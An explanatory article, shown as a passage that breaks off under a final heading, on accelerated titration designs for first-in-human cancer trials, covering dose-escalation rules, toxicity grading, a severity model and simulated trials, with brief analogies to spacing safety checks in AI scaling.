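# Accelerated titration designs: large early dose steps in first-in-human trials, and whether AI scaling could follow them

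## How do first-in-human cancer trials normally raise the dose?

An accelerated titration design is a plan for the first trial of a cancer drug in people. Titration means adjusting a dose step by step according to its effects. In an accelerated design, investigators start with one patient per dose and may roughly double the dose each time, then slow down once side effects appear. *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, 1997) proposed such designs as an alternative to a slower procedure that most cancer trials used then and most still use today.

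### Why the first dose is low, and why patients take it

Before a new cancer drug reaches people, its developers know roughly what dose kills a mouse or a dog, but can only estimate what dose a person will tolerate. The first trial in people, called a phase I trial, therefore starts at a dose expected to be safe. Investigators then raise the dose because they generally assume that a higher dose of a cancer drug is more likely to work. Raising it too fast exposes patients to excessive toxicity, but raising it too slowly denies them doses that might help. Rubinstein and Simon's *Phase I Clinical Trial Design* calls this the fundamental conflict of phase I trials.

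Most first trials of other kinds of drug enrol healthy volunteers, as *Healthy Volunteer Studies in the Development of Anticancer Drugs with Genotoxic Findings* notes, but cancer trials traditionally have not. Classical chemotherapy has a narrow margin between useful and harmful doses and can cause lasting DNA damage, a risk that investigators thought acceptable only for people who already had cancer. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* adds that newer drugs aimed at specific molecules are often less toxic, which has opened some cancer research to healthy volunteers. The typical participant is still someone with advanced cancer for whom standard treatments have failed.

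Chihara, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Early drug development in solid tumours*, analysed 465 phase I trials, with 13,847 patients, that the US National Cancer Institute sponsored between 2000 and 2019. Treatment caused or may have caused the deaths of 0.7% of the patients. Tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 12.2% of those whose response the investigators could assess, but in only 3.5% of those who received a single drug. Few of the trials were first-in-human, so these figures are only a rough guide to outcomes with an entirely new drug.

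### Grades of harm and the dose a trial looks for

Investigators need a common scale of harm to decide whether to raise the dose. The current one is the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025), which has five grades of toxicity. Grade 1 is mild and needs no treatment. Grade 2 is moderate and may call for minor treatment or interfere with tasks such as shopping and cooking. Grade 3 is severe enough to put a patient in hospital or prevent them from washing and dressing unaided, but is not immediately life-threatening. Grade 4 is life-threatening, and grade 5 is death. Anaemia, a shortage of the blood's oxygen-carrying haemoglobin, reaches grade 2 when the haemoglobin level falls below 10 grams per decilitre and grade 3 when it falls below 8, at which point the patient needs a transfusion.

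A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a side effect severe enough to count against raising the dose further, usually one of grade 3 or worse during the first course. A course is one round of treatment and the observation period that follows. Each trial's protocol specifies in advance which side effects count. Many protocols exclude a grade 3 fall in white blood cells if the patient has no fever or infection, and some include a grade 2 effect on the nervous system.

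A cohort is a group of patients who start at the same dose before the investigators decide on the next one. In American trials, the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose at which the share of patients with a DLT stays below a set limit, commonly one third. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) notes that European and Japanese trials instead use MTD for the lowest dose that reaches the limit. The recommended phase 2 dose (RP2D), used in the next stage of testing, is much the same under either definition, because American trials recommend the MTD itself while European and Japanese trials recommend one level below it. Simon and colleagues use the American meaning.

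### The starting dose and the steps

The usual starting dose in the 1990s was one tenth of the LD10, the dose lethal to 10% of animals, in the most sensitive species tested. Investigators convert doses between species by body surface area, in milligrams per square metre, because toxic doses in those units are roughly the same from mouse to human. The mouse LD10 therefore roughly predicts the human maximum tolerated dose (MTD), and dividing it by ten leaves a margin for error.

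The margin is not excessive. Rubinstein and Simon report that mouse data alone was not enough to predict the human MTD safely for about a fifth of some 90 drugs, which is why investigators also test a second species, usually dogs in America and rats in Europe. Regulators have since begun basing starting doses on severely toxic doses instead of lethal ones. *S9 Nonclinical Evaluation for Anticancer Pharmaceuticals* (2010), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes a common starting point of one tenth of the dose that is severely toxic to 10% of rodents, or one sixth of the highest dose that is not severely toxic to a non-rodent if that is the more suitable species.

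Trials traditionally raise the starting dose by "modified Fibonacci" increments of 100%, 67%, 50% and 40%, then 33% for every later step. Each increment is a percentage of the previous dose, so a drug that starts at 10 mg goes to 20 mg, then to about 33, 50 and 70 mg. The scheme is meant to raise the dose quickly while it is probably far from the MTD and more carefully later. If the mouse LD10 did predict the human MTD, the tenfold increase would take five or six steps.

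The modified Fibonacci series has less mathematical basis than its name suggests. In the true Fibonacci series (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13...), each number is the sum of the two before it, and the increases settle at about 61%, compared with 33% in the modified series. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, examined 81 trials that claimed to follow the modified series and found increments so varied that they advised dropping the term. In 13 of the trials, at least one step was well above what the series allows. Simon and colleagues also saw no real justification for the series, and used a constant 40% step in their comparisons.

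### The 3+3 rule

The increments fix how far apart the doses lie. A separate rule governs when to move between them, and the standard one is the 3+3 design. Jaki, Clive and Weir trace it to a book chapter from a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. Three patients start at a dose, and the investigators observe them for one course. What follows depends on how many have a DLT:

- None of the three: the next three patients start one level higher.
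- One of the three: three more patients start at the same dose. If none of the new three has a DLT, the next cohort goes one level higher. If any of them does, at least two of the six have had one, and the dose is above the MTD.
- Two or all three: the dose is above the MTD, and no more patients start there.

When a dose proves too high, the investigators return to the level below. If only three patients have been treated at that level, the investigators add three more. The level becomes the MTD if no more than one of its six patients has a DLT; otherwise they go down another level.

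Suppose none of the 12 patients on the first four levels has a DLT. On level five, one of the first three patients has a DLT, so three more are treated at that level, and none of them has one. The trial moves to level six, where two of three patients have a DLT. Level five is the MTD because only one of its six patients had a DLT, and the trial ends after 21 patients.

The rule can be applied without a statistician and assumes only that the drug's toxicity rises with dose. It is also fairly good at avoiding large errors. Rubinstein and Simon calculate that a trial has a 91% chance of going above a dose that causes DLT in 10% of patients, and a 92% chance of stopping at one that causes it in 60%. But at a dose that causes DLT in 30% of patients, the chance of going higher is 49%.

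Groups of three and six patients are too small to estimate the DLT rate precisely. Jaki and colleagues point out that when one of three patients has a DLT, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 90.6%. They also object that the decision at each dose ignores results from the other doses, and they recommend statistical models that pool the results. Few trialists have followed that advice. In *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) found that about 74% of dose-raising cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022 used the 3+3 design, down from 88% in an earlier review. Nearly half of the recent trials never reached an MTD.

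### What a low start costs

If the starting dose is far too low, more patients must go through the trial before the dose becomes useful, although the low dose doesn't harm anyone directly. The table gives the dose at each level as a multiple of the starting dose, and counts the patients if three start at every level and none has a DLT.

| Dose level | Modified Fibonacci steps | Constant 40% steps | Patients so far |
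|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 9 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 8 | 16 | 10.5 | 24 |
| 11 | 39 | 29 | 33 |

With 40% steps, a trial of a drug whose MTD is 29 times the starting dose reaches the MTD at the eleventh level, with the 31st to 33rd patients. Of those 33 people, 27 started at about half the MTD or less, and 15 at less than one seventh of it. Most responses occur close to the recommended dose, though tumours occasionally shrink at a small fraction of it. Each cohort must also finish a course before the next one starts, so with three-week courses, eleven levels need at least 33 weeks, however many patients are waiting.

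Real trials have come close to this. The first trial of paclitaxel, now a widely used chemotherapy drug, took 34 patients and 11 dose levels, according to Le Tourneau and colleagues' list of approved drugs. Irinotecan's took 17 patients and four levels. The number of levels therefore depends heavily on how well animal tests predict the human dose, which nobody knows at the start. Simon and colleagues estimated, for 20 past trials of nine drugs, how many 40% increases separated the starting dose from the dose at which an average patient has an even chance of moderate or worse toxicity. The estimates ranged from 3.5 to 18.5. Fourteen trials needed fewer than nine increases, and the other six needed more than 13.

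An extreme case is DMXAA, a drug that attacks the blood vessels of tumours. Jameson, Thompson and colleagues (2003), in *Clinical aspects of a phase I trial of 5,6-dimethylxanthenone-4-acetic acid (DMXAA)*, started at the customary one tenth of the mouse LD10, which was 6 mg per square metre. The MTD was 3,700 mg, more than 600 times higher. Blood samples at the first level showed that patients' exposure to the drug was about one thirtieth of what the mouse data predicted, so the investigators began to double the dose. They went back to smaller steps after a possible sign of biological activity at 160 mg. Even so, the trial went through 19 dose levels and enrolled 63 patients, including three who came back for a higher dose. One patient had a partial response at 1,100 mg, but the investigators could not formally confirm it.

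First-in-human cancer trials usually forbid intrapatient escalation (raising a patient's dose from one course to the next). The DMXAA protocol originally did too, and the investigators allowed patients to re-enter at a higher level only after they had seen the partial response. Patients needed a life expectancy of just over three months to enrol, so many of those who started early were unlikely to live until the trial reached useful doses.

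By the 1990s this undertreatment had become the main complaint against the standard design. Simon and colleagues acknowledged that most patients in phase I trials would not benefit even at the MTD, but they argued that a much lower dose probably reduces whatever chance there is, and that most volunteers hope for some benefit. They also complained that trials took too long when the starting dose was far below the MTD.

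They also objected that investigators learn little from the standard design. Each patient normally stays at one dose or goes down, so investigators cannot see how much the tolerable dose differs from person to person. Because only the first course counts towards the decision to escalate, the trial also gives almost no information about cumulative toxicity, which is harm that builds up over repeated courses. A drug can therefore pass the 3+3 rule at a dose that patients tolerate for one course but not for four.

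All of these complaints concern the low doses more than the final approach to the MTD, where few would want larger steps or fewer patients. Can investigators move through the early levels faster without exposing more people to serious harm? Developers of the most capable AI systems face a similar choice. They train successive models with increasing amounts of effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) and must decide how far to scale between safety checks. Frequent checks take time and effort, but wider spacing makes it more likely that a model will acquire a dangerous ability before anyone has tested for it.

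## How does an accelerated titration design work, step by step?

The accelerated designs move through the low doses faster but keep the 3+3 rule for the final approach to the MTD. Simon and colleagues numbered the standard design 1 and their three accelerated versions 2, 3 and 4.

The rules depend on each patient's worst side effect in each course, which is classed as none or mild (grades 0-1), moderate (grade 2), dose-limiting (grade 3) or unacceptable (grades 4 and 5). Simon and colleagues grouped grades 0 and 1 because in people with advanced cancer it is hard to tell whether the drug or the disease caused a mild abnormality. Investigators need to define these categories separately for each organ system.

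### The four designs

Design 1 is the 3+3 rule with constant 40% steps and no intrapatient escalation.

Design 2 has the same 40% steps but begins with an accelerated phase, in which only one new patient starts at each dose. This phase ends at the first DLT or the second case of grade 2 toxicity, whichever comes first. Only side effects in a patient's first course count.

Design 3 uses the same switch rule as design 2 but takes double steps during the accelerated phase. Investigators skip every other dose level, so each step nearly doubles the dose (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96). Reaching 29 times the starting dose takes five double steps instead of ten single ones.

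Design 4 also has double steps, but a DLT or a grade 2 effect counts towards the switch in whichever course it occurs. Suppose the first patient has a DLT in her third course, while the third patient is in his first. The DLT ends the accelerated phase under design 4, but under design 3 it doesn't affect the doses for new patients, and the next patient may start at nearly double the dose.

| | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 |
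|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patients per dose at first | 3 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Early dose steps | 40% | 40% | 96% | 96% |
| What ends the accelerated phase | No such phase | One DLT or second grade 2 effect | One DLT or second grade 2 effect | One DLT or second grade 2 effect |
| Courses that count towards the switch | – | First only | First only | Any |
| Afterwards | – | As design 1 | As design 1 | As design 1 |

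Simon and colleagues chose 40% partly because it is close to the 33% that investigators already used for later steps. They also thought that patients usually differ too much for a trial to find the right dose more precisely than that.

### The switch to larger groups

At the switch, the investigators start two more patients at the current dose, making three in total, and follow design 1 from then on. If a first-course DLT at that dose caused the switch, it counts towards the 3+3 rule, so one more DLT at that dose puts it above the MTD and the next patients start one level lower. If the last increase was a double step, no patient has started at that lower level before.

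The accelerated phase ends at the first DLT or the second grade 2 effect. Simon and colleagues counted grade 2 effects as an added precaution, and they waited for a second because the first may have nothing to do with the drug. The patients are very ill, with a variety of cancers, and many take other medicines. Switching at the first grade 2 effect could therefore slow the trial because of an unrelated illness, while the dose was still far too low. The two effects can be of different kinds, such as a rash in one patient and diarrhoea in another.

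The abstract refers to two patients with grade 2 toxicity, but the appendix refers to two instances, which under design 4 could both come from one patient in successive courses. Investigators have to specify in the protocol which criterion applies.

If the drug did cause the first grade 2 effect, waiting for a second case means the next patient may receive nearly twice the dose. Simon and colleagues suggested an extra check for design 4, and *Accelerated Titration Designs* (Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein, 2006) lists it as part of the design. After the first grade 2 effect, the accelerated phase continues only if two other patients have taken that dose or a higher one, in any course, without moderate or worse toxicity. If fewer than two have, one or two new patients start at the dose where the effect occurred before the trial goes higher.

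The check matters most when patients leave early. Design 4 is safer than design 3 only because of what investigators learn from second and third courses, and many patients stay for only one or two courses because their tumours keep growing. Simon and colleagues saw no need for the check in design 2, where the steps are smaller and only first courses count.

Dancey and colleagues found 36 published trials that used the designs, 28 of them with the double steps of design 3 or 4. Many investigators have chosen more cautious rules than the original ones. Some ended the accelerated phase at the first sign of any toxicity, or at a dose fixed in advance from mouse data. Others used steps of 15% to 30% instead of 40% after the accelerated phase.

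Investigators in recent trials have been similarly cautious. In *Phase I Study of Rogocekib* (2026), they tested a cancer drug in one patient per dose at 10, 20, 40 and 70 mg, and one adverse event of grade 2 or worse was enough to end this phase. They then used the 3+3 rule at 105, 140 and 175 mg. *Phase I trial and pharmacokinetic study of berubicin (RTA 744)* (2026) describes a similar rule for a brain tumour drug. The investigators doubled the dose from one patient to the next until the first grade 2 side effect, then switched to groups of three and modified Fibonacci steps. They excluded side effects that they could attribute to the cancer, another illness or another medicine.

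### Raising the dose of patients already in the trial

Simon and colleagues also needed a rule for patients who stay for further courses, and they compared two. Option A keeps the usual ban on intrapatient escalation, and a patient with grade 3 or worse toxicity drops one level for the next course. Option B lifts the ban, and the next dose depends on the course that the patient has just finished:

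- After grade 0-1 toxicity, the dose goes up.
- After grade 2 toxicity, it stays the same.
- After grade 3 or worse, it goes down one level if the patient remains in the trial, though Dancey and colleagues note that such patients generally leave.

Dose increases are double steps during the accelerated phase of designs 3 and 4, and single steps at all other times. Decreases are always single steps. Any design can be combined with either option, and a number and a letter identify each combination, so 1A is the standard trial and 4B is design 4 with intrapatient escalation. Of the 36 trials that Dancey and colleagues reviewed, 20 allowed intrapatient escalation.

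Option B helps people who enrol early and shows investigators how much one person can tolerate, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Le Tourneau and colleagues point out that a patient who falls ill in a third course, at a third dose, may be reacting to the latest dose or to the total dose so far. Simon and colleagues proposed a statistical model of toxicity to separate these effects, but investigators often skip it and determine the MTD by the 3+3 rule alone.

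Some protocols also require at least one new patient to have tried a dose before a returning patient can move up to it. Dancey and colleagues call this rule cumbersome, but it can make the trial safer and helps distinguish immediate from cumulative harm.

### A simulated trial from start to finish

Simon and colleagues illustrated the rules by simulating a single trial of design 4 with option B. They took the imaginary drug's toxicity from a real trial of chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, an experimental cancer drug. Every patient stays for three courses, and a new patient starts each time a course ends.

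Patient 1 starts at level 1 and has at most mild side effects, so she takes level 3 in her second course and level 5 in her third. Patient 2 starts at level 3 and patient 3 at level 5. Returning patients move up to the same dose that the next new patient starts on, so three people take level 5 at the same time, although only one started there. The same is true of levels 7 and 9. If patients stay in the trial, intrapatient escalation therefore gives the investigators more evidence about each dose than the phrase "one patient per dose" suggests.

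Patient 4 has the trial's first grade 2 effect in her second course, at level 9, and stays at that level for her third. Patients 3 and 5 have taken level 9 in the same period without moderate toxicity, so the extra check would not have required anyone else to start there. Patient 6 starts at level 11 and has a grade 2 effect in her first course. This is the second grade 2 effect in the trial, so the accelerated phase ends. Under design 3, patient 4's second-course effect would not have counted, and the next patient would have started at level 13.

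Two more patients then start at level 11, and the trial continues in single steps with three patients per level. The table shows where all 26 patients started and what happened in their first courses.

| Starting level | Multiple of first dose | Patients | Grade 2 in first course | DLT or worse in first course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 to 15 | 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 29 | 6 to 8 | 1 | 0 |
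| 12 | 40 | 9 to 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 57 | 12 to 14 | 2 | 0 |
| 14 | 79 | 15 to 17, 24 to 26 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 111 | 18 to 23 | 3 | 2 |

At level 15, patient 19 has a grade 3 effect, so the investigators expand the group from three to six. Patient 22 then has a grade 4 effect. These two DLTs among six patients put level 15 above the MTD, so three more patients start at level 14. None of the six patients at level 14 has a DLT in the first course, so level 14 becomes the recommended dose.

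The trial passed the first ten dose levels with five patients. Under design 1, 30 patients would have started at those levels, and with the same results at higher levels, the trial would have needed 51 patients instead of 26. However, intrapatient escalation did little for the first patients. By her third course, patient 1 was taking 3.8 times the starting dose, which was still only about a twentieth of the dose recommended at the end of the trial.

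The later courses were less reassuring than the first ones. Five patients had grade 3 or 4 toxicity at some point, three of them only after their own doses had gone up. Patient 25 started at level 14 without trouble, then had a grade 4 effect in her second course at level 15, which had already proved too high for new patients. Patient 10 had a grade 3 effect at level 14 in her third course, before any new patient had started there. This effect did not stop the trial from raising the dose for new patients, because after the switch only first-course DLTs affect their starting dose.

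The usual standard gave dose level 14. Simon and colleagues fitted their toxicity model to all the courses and estimated level 16 or 17 for an average patient and level 14 or 15 for an unusually sensitive one.

### Where the ideas came from

*Design and Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trials* (Storer, 1989) proposed starting with single patients. Under a simple rule, each patient takes the next dose up if the previous patient had no toxic response, and the next dose down otherwise. A trial that uses this rule throughout tends to settle around the dose that is toxic to half of patients, which is too high, so Storer used it only until the first toxic response. The next patient then started one level lower, under a more cautious rule. In his simulations, the single-patient stage added only about three to six patients on average. His design had no double steps and ignored moderate toxicity, so it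 would have kept accelerating until a patient had a severe side effect.

Jerry Collins, later a co-author of Simon's, had already proposed larger early steps in 1986, guided by measurements of how much of the drug reached patients' blood. Collins (1993), in *Use of Pharmacokinetics and Pharmacodynamics in Preclinical Studies*, argued that exposure, meaning the concentration in the blood multiplied by time, predicts toxicity across species better than dose does. Rubinstein and Simon explain that the target was the exposure found in mice at the LD10. In one version of the scheme, the first step multiplies the dose by the square root of the ratio of the target to the exposure in the first patients. If their exposure is 1/25 of the target, the next dose is five times the current dose. In the other version, investigators double the dose until exposure reaches 40% of the target. Both versions then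 return to modified Fibonacci steps.

Collins reported that the approach had saved 12 to 24 months in some trials. But laboratory results had to arrive before each new dose, which investigators found burdensome. Le Tourneau and colleagues add that if one patient clears the drug unusually fast, the next may receive a dangerous dose. Mouse data could also be misleading. Rubinstein and Simon describe a drug, I-Dox, which humans but not mice convert into another toxic compound. That compound reached ten times the concentration of the drug itself. The method fell out of regular use. A practical advantage of accelerated titration is that it needs only the side-effect data investigators already record.

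Intrapatient escalation came from Lewis Sheiner's work on long-term drug treatment. In *A simulation study comparing designs for dose ranging*, Sheiner, Hashimoto and Beal (1991) argued that investigators need to know how widely patients' responses vary in order to choose a first dose and adjust it. For diseases that stay stable long enough, Sheiner favoured raising each patient's dose until it had the desired effect. Simon and colleagues applied the method to advanced cancer, which rarely stays stable, and raised the dose until side effects appeared.

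### Replacing the 3+3 stage

A trial can use a design other than 3+3 after the accelerated phase. Simon and colleagues suggested that investigators could use a statistical model to choose doses after the switch, and many later trials have combined a single-patient first stage with a newer design for the second.

In a model-based second stage, statisticians estimate how the chance of a DLT rises with dose, update the estimate as results come in, and assign the next patients a dose with an estimated DLT rate close to the target. The original version of this approach, the continual reassessment method, exposed some patients to excessive doses because the first assignments depended on a guess that could be badly wrong. Starting at low doses provides some human data before the model has much influence. Many trials also have overdose control, which bars any dose with too high an estimated probability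 of exceeding the MTD, for example above 25%.

An interval-based second stage needs no calculation during the trial. In the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, investigators compare the share of patients who had a DLT at the current dose to two boundaries set before the trial. *Phase I study of niraparib with radiotherapy* (2026) gives the boundaries for a target DLT rate of 30%. The dose goes up if the share is 23.65% or less, goes down if it is 35.85% or more, and otherwise stays the same. With three patients, the dose goes up after no DLTs, stays the same after one and goes down after two, much as in a 3+3 trial. If two of six patients have DLTs, the share is 33%, so BOIN allows more patients to start at that dose, whereas the 3+3 rule would place it above the MTD.

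*Estimands for Early‐Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology* (2025) describes a protocol that combines BOIN with an accelerated opening. It was used in the first human trial of NM21-1480, a cancer drug from Numab Therapeutics. The investigators planned eight dose levels from 0.15 to 1,400 mg, so the average step was almost fourfold, far larger than Simon and colleagues' double step. At least one patient was to start at each level until someone had an adverse event of grade 2 or worse. From then on, each level needed at least three patients, and the BOIN rules decided the next dose. The larger groups would begin at level 5 even if no such event had occurred. The trial enrolled 26 patients, one of whom had a DLT.

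Other trials use a switch rule that changes only the size of the dose steps. In *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437* (2026), a trial of an antibody drug for breast, ovarian and endometrial cancer, a model guided the dose throughout. The protocol allowed steps of up to threefold, and the investigators could lower this limit to twofold after one DLT or two significant treatment-related effects of grade 2 or worse.

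## Why might doubling the dose be safe until moderate side effects appear?

The case for doubling is that, as the dose rises, patients should have moderate side effects well before severe ones. If nobody has had a moderate effect yet, the dose that causes severe toxicity should still be some way above the current one. Simon and colleagues described this order with a mathematical model, which can be used to calculate how far above the current dose it has to be.

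### A model of severity

The model gives the severity of a patient's worst side effect in one course of treatment:

y = log(d + αD) + β + ε

- y is severity on a continuous scale. Nobody observes it directly, because investigators record only the grade.
- d is the dose in the current course, and D is the total dose the patient took in earlier courses.
- α (alpha) is the fraction of that earlier total that still counts. If α is zero, the drug has no cumulative toxicity.
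- β (beta) is the patient's own sensitivity to the drug, which stays the same from course to course. Its standard deviation, σβ, measures how much patients differ from one another.
- ε (epsilon) is chance variation between courses in the same patient at the same dose. Its standard deviation is σε.

Three thresholds convert severity into grades. A patient has grade 0-1 toxicity if severity is below K1, grade 2 if it is between K1 and K2, a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) if it is between K2 and K3, and grade 4 or worse if it is above K3.

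Because the model uses the logarithm of the dose, each 40% step adds about 0.34 to severity at any point in the trial. The distances between the thresholds can therefore be counted in dose steps.

Simon and colleagues assumed that β and ε both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. The share of patients with grade 2 or worse toxicity in a course is then

Φ[(log(d + αD) + μ − K1) / √(σβ² + σε²)]

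where μ is the average sensitivity, which they set to zero. The top line is the distance between the dose and the threshold, and the bottom line is the combined spread within and between patients. Φ, the normal distribution function, converts the result into a share: 0 becomes 50%, −1 becomes 16% and −2 becomes 2.3%. Putting K2 in place of K1 gives the share with a DLT or worse, and K3 gives the share with grade 4.

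### The gap between a warning and a DLT

If a drug affected every patient in exactly the same way every time, only mild side effects in one patient would mean the dose was below K1. If K2 were more than two steps above K1, a double step might then give the next patient a moderate side effect but couldn't cause a DLT, so the investigators would get a warning before anyone was seriously harmed. If K2 were less than two steps above K1, a double step could take the dose from below K1 to above K2, and the first side effect worse than mild might be a DLT.

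The main condition is therefore that the gap between moderate and dose-limiting toxicity is wide compared with the dose step. Dancey and colleagues relied on this condition when they defended the designs. For chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, the drug in the simulated trial described earlier, they estimated the gap at about four dose levels, or nearly a fourfold increase in dose. They concluded that accelerated escalation was likely to be safe for patients in general and for any individual patient. A similar condition would apply to an AI developer's safety buffer, the distance between the point where a warning test triggers and the capability threshold it protects.

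Many drugs do not meet the condition. Simon and colleagues estimated that the gap was wider than two 40% steps in 12 of 20 past trials, equal to two steps in one, and narrower in the other seven. In four of those seven, it was narrower than a single step. Narrow gaps tended to recur with the same drug, appearing in all three trials of pyrazine diazohydroxide and both trials of 9-aminocamptothecin.

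Investigators cannot measure the gap before the trial and can estimate it only roughly afterward. When Simon and colleagues fitted the model to their simulated trial, they estimated a gap of 4.1 steps, close to the true value of 4.6, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 7.0. Data from 26 patients, each with up to three courses, could not rule out a gap narrower than a double step.

### The same doubling with two drugs

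Applying the formula to two of the 20 trials shows why the gap matters. In trial 88-127 of chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, K1 was 13.7 dose steps above the starting dose, K2 was 4.6 steps above K1, and K3 was 2.9 steps above K2. The spread was 0.62 between patients and 0.90 within patients, which combine to 1.09, or 3.25 dose steps.

In trial 92-108 of 9-aminocamptothecin, K1 was 6.4 steps above the starting dose. K2 was only 0.48 steps above K1, so a dose 18% above the one that typically caused moderate toxicity would typically cause a DLT. K3 was another 0.39 steps above K2. The spreads of 0.24 and 0.11 combine to 0.26, or 0.78 steps. Neither trial showed substantial cumulative toxicity, so α is zero in both calculations.

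Suppose each trial has reached a dose at which about 30% of patients would have moderate or worse toxicity. That dose is 12 steps above the starting dose for the first drug and six for the second. For the first drug, it is 9.2 steps below the grade 4 threshold (12 − 21.2 = −9.2). Dividing −9.2 by the spread of 3.25 gives −2.83, so the risk of grade 4 toxicity is Φ(−2.83), or 0.2%. The table shows how a double step changes each risk.

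| Share of patients with | Chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, 12 steps | Same drug, 14 steps | 9-aminocamptothecin, 6 steps | Same drug, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 2 or worse | 30% | 54% | 31% | 98% |
| DLT or worse | 2.6% | 9.3% | 13% | 92% |
| Grade 4 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 82% |

At the lower dose, the two drugs are about equally likely to cause a warning sign in a patient. Doubling the dose of the first drug leaves a small risk of life-threatening toxicity, while doubling the dose of the second makes it the usual result. Both double steps would occur in designs 3 and 4, which use every even-numbered step.

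The two drugs also differ in spread, but the gap matters more. If chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide kept its wide gap but had the other drug's small spread, doubling the dose that caused moderate toxicity in 30% of patients would cause a DLT in fewer than one patient in 10,000.

Intrapatient escalation is also risky when the doses that cause moderate and severe toxicity are close together. A patient of average sensitivity has only an 11% chance of moderate or worse toxicity at six steps of 9-aminocamptothecin. If she moves up to eight steps for her next course, which doubles her dose, her chance of grade 4 toxicity is 99%. Her doctors can predict almost nothing about how she will respond to the doubled dose from the fact that she tolerated the lower one.

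Dahut and colleagues (1996), in *Phase-I and Pharmacological Study of 9-Aminocamptothecin Given by 72-Hour Infusion*, found a similarly steep rise in real patients. Among those not taking a drug to stimulate white-cell production, two of the eight given 47 micrograms per square metre per hour had a dangerous fall in white blood cells in their first course. At 59 micrograms, a dose only 26% higher, both of the two patients treated did. Two patients are very few, but doubling the dose from 47 would have taken it past 59, to 94.

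The trial also illustrates a weakness of the model, which puts the worst side effect in any organ on a single scale. Of 39 patients who started at 25 micrograms or more, with or without white-cell support, 54% eventually had grade 2 fatigue and only 8% had grade 3 fatigue. Fatigue alone would have suggested a comfortable safety margin, but the effect on white blood cells limited the dose. A moderate side effect in one organ may reveal little about how close another is to failing.

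In Simon and colleagues' simulations, designs 2 and 4 added more than three cases of grade 4 toxicity per trial for only three of the 20 sets of estimates, including the set for trial 92-108. In all three, the threshold for life-threatening toxicity (K3) was only about one 40% step above the threshold for moderate toxicity (K1), so even the smaller steps could take a patient from moderate to life-threatening toxicity.

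### How little one patient reveals

The calculations so far have used the true risks at each dose, but investigators in the accelerated phase have to infer those risks from one new patient at a time. A dose that causes a DLT in 30% of patients will pass a single-patient cohort 70% of the time. Three patients would all avoid a DLT at that dose 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The full 3+3 rule is more lenient than requiring three patients without a DLT, and would pass the dose 49% of the time.

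The errors compound over several doses. Suppose three successive doses cause a DLT in 10%, 30% and 60% of patients. If one patient is treated at each dose, the chance that none of the three has a DLT is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 25%. Under the 3+3 rule, the chance of escalating past all three doses is about 4%.

One patient without a DLT rules out very little. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true DLT rate could still be as high as 95%. Three patients without a DLT lower that limit to 63%, which is still high.

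Watching for moderate side effects makes up for some of this, because they are more common than DLTs and so more likely to show up in a single patient. How much it helps again depends on the gap. At a dose of chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide that causes DLTs in 30% of patients, 81% have at least a moderate side effect. The chance of seeing at least one DLT among three patients at that dose is 66%, so watching one patient for moderate effects is more likely to give a warning than watching three only for DLTs. With 9-aminocamptothecin, a single patient at the equivalent dose would have only a 53% chance of at least a moderate effect, so watching three patients for DLTs would be the better test.

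Results from larger groups can also be misleading. In the simulated trial of design 4, the 3+3 rule placed level 15 above the MTD, although the true DLT rate there was only 9%. Simon and colleagues defined the true MTD as the highest dose at which fewer than 25% of patients have a first-course DLT. That was level 17, three levels above the dose the trial recommended. Underestimating the MTD leads to undertreatment of later patients rather than toxicity.

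### Differences between patients

A single patient is a poor guide partly because patients vary in how much of a drug they can tolerate. At 14 steps of chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, a patient of average sensitivity has a 5% chance of a DLT, while a patient one standard deviation more sensitive has an 18% chance. If the first patient at a new dose happens to be tolerant, the next patient gets nearly double that dose and may be more sensitive.

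Dancey and colleagues showed that the same problem affects the recommended dose. With the parameters fitted to the simulated trial, the typical patient's chance of a DLT at levels 16 and 17 was below 30%, but for roughly the most sensitive sixth of patients it was at least 40% to 60%. Simon and colleagues concluded that any single dose would overtreat some patients and undertreat others. *Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols that Extend Naturally to Admit Titration* (2025) criticizes cancer trials for still generally seeking one dose for everyone, even though investigators have long known that patients differ.

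Intrapatient escalation is supposed to help because each patient's dose is adjusted to her own reactions. It works best when patients differ greatly but each reacts consistently from course to course. But in 14 of the 20 trials, the estimated variation within patients was larger than the variation between them. Some of the variation within patients may have come from the cancer or from other medicines. Simon and colleagues expected more consistent results if investigators planned for titration from the start and watched for these problems.

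Some direct evidence suggests that mild side effects predict worse ones in the same person. *Analysis of the time course and prognostic factors determining toxicity* followed patients receiving continuous infusions of fluorouracil, a common chemotherapy drug. The risk that mouth sores would become moderate or worse was 3.5% lower for each day that passed before mild sores first appeared, or about 30% lower for a ten-day delay. For a skin reaction of the hands and feet, the risk was only 1% lower per day. The usual time to a first mild side effect was 28 days, about as long as many trials wait before raising the dose. The study supports the idea that mild effects can warn of worse ones, but it did not test whether the warning would come in time if the dose doubled.

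### Effects that come late or build up

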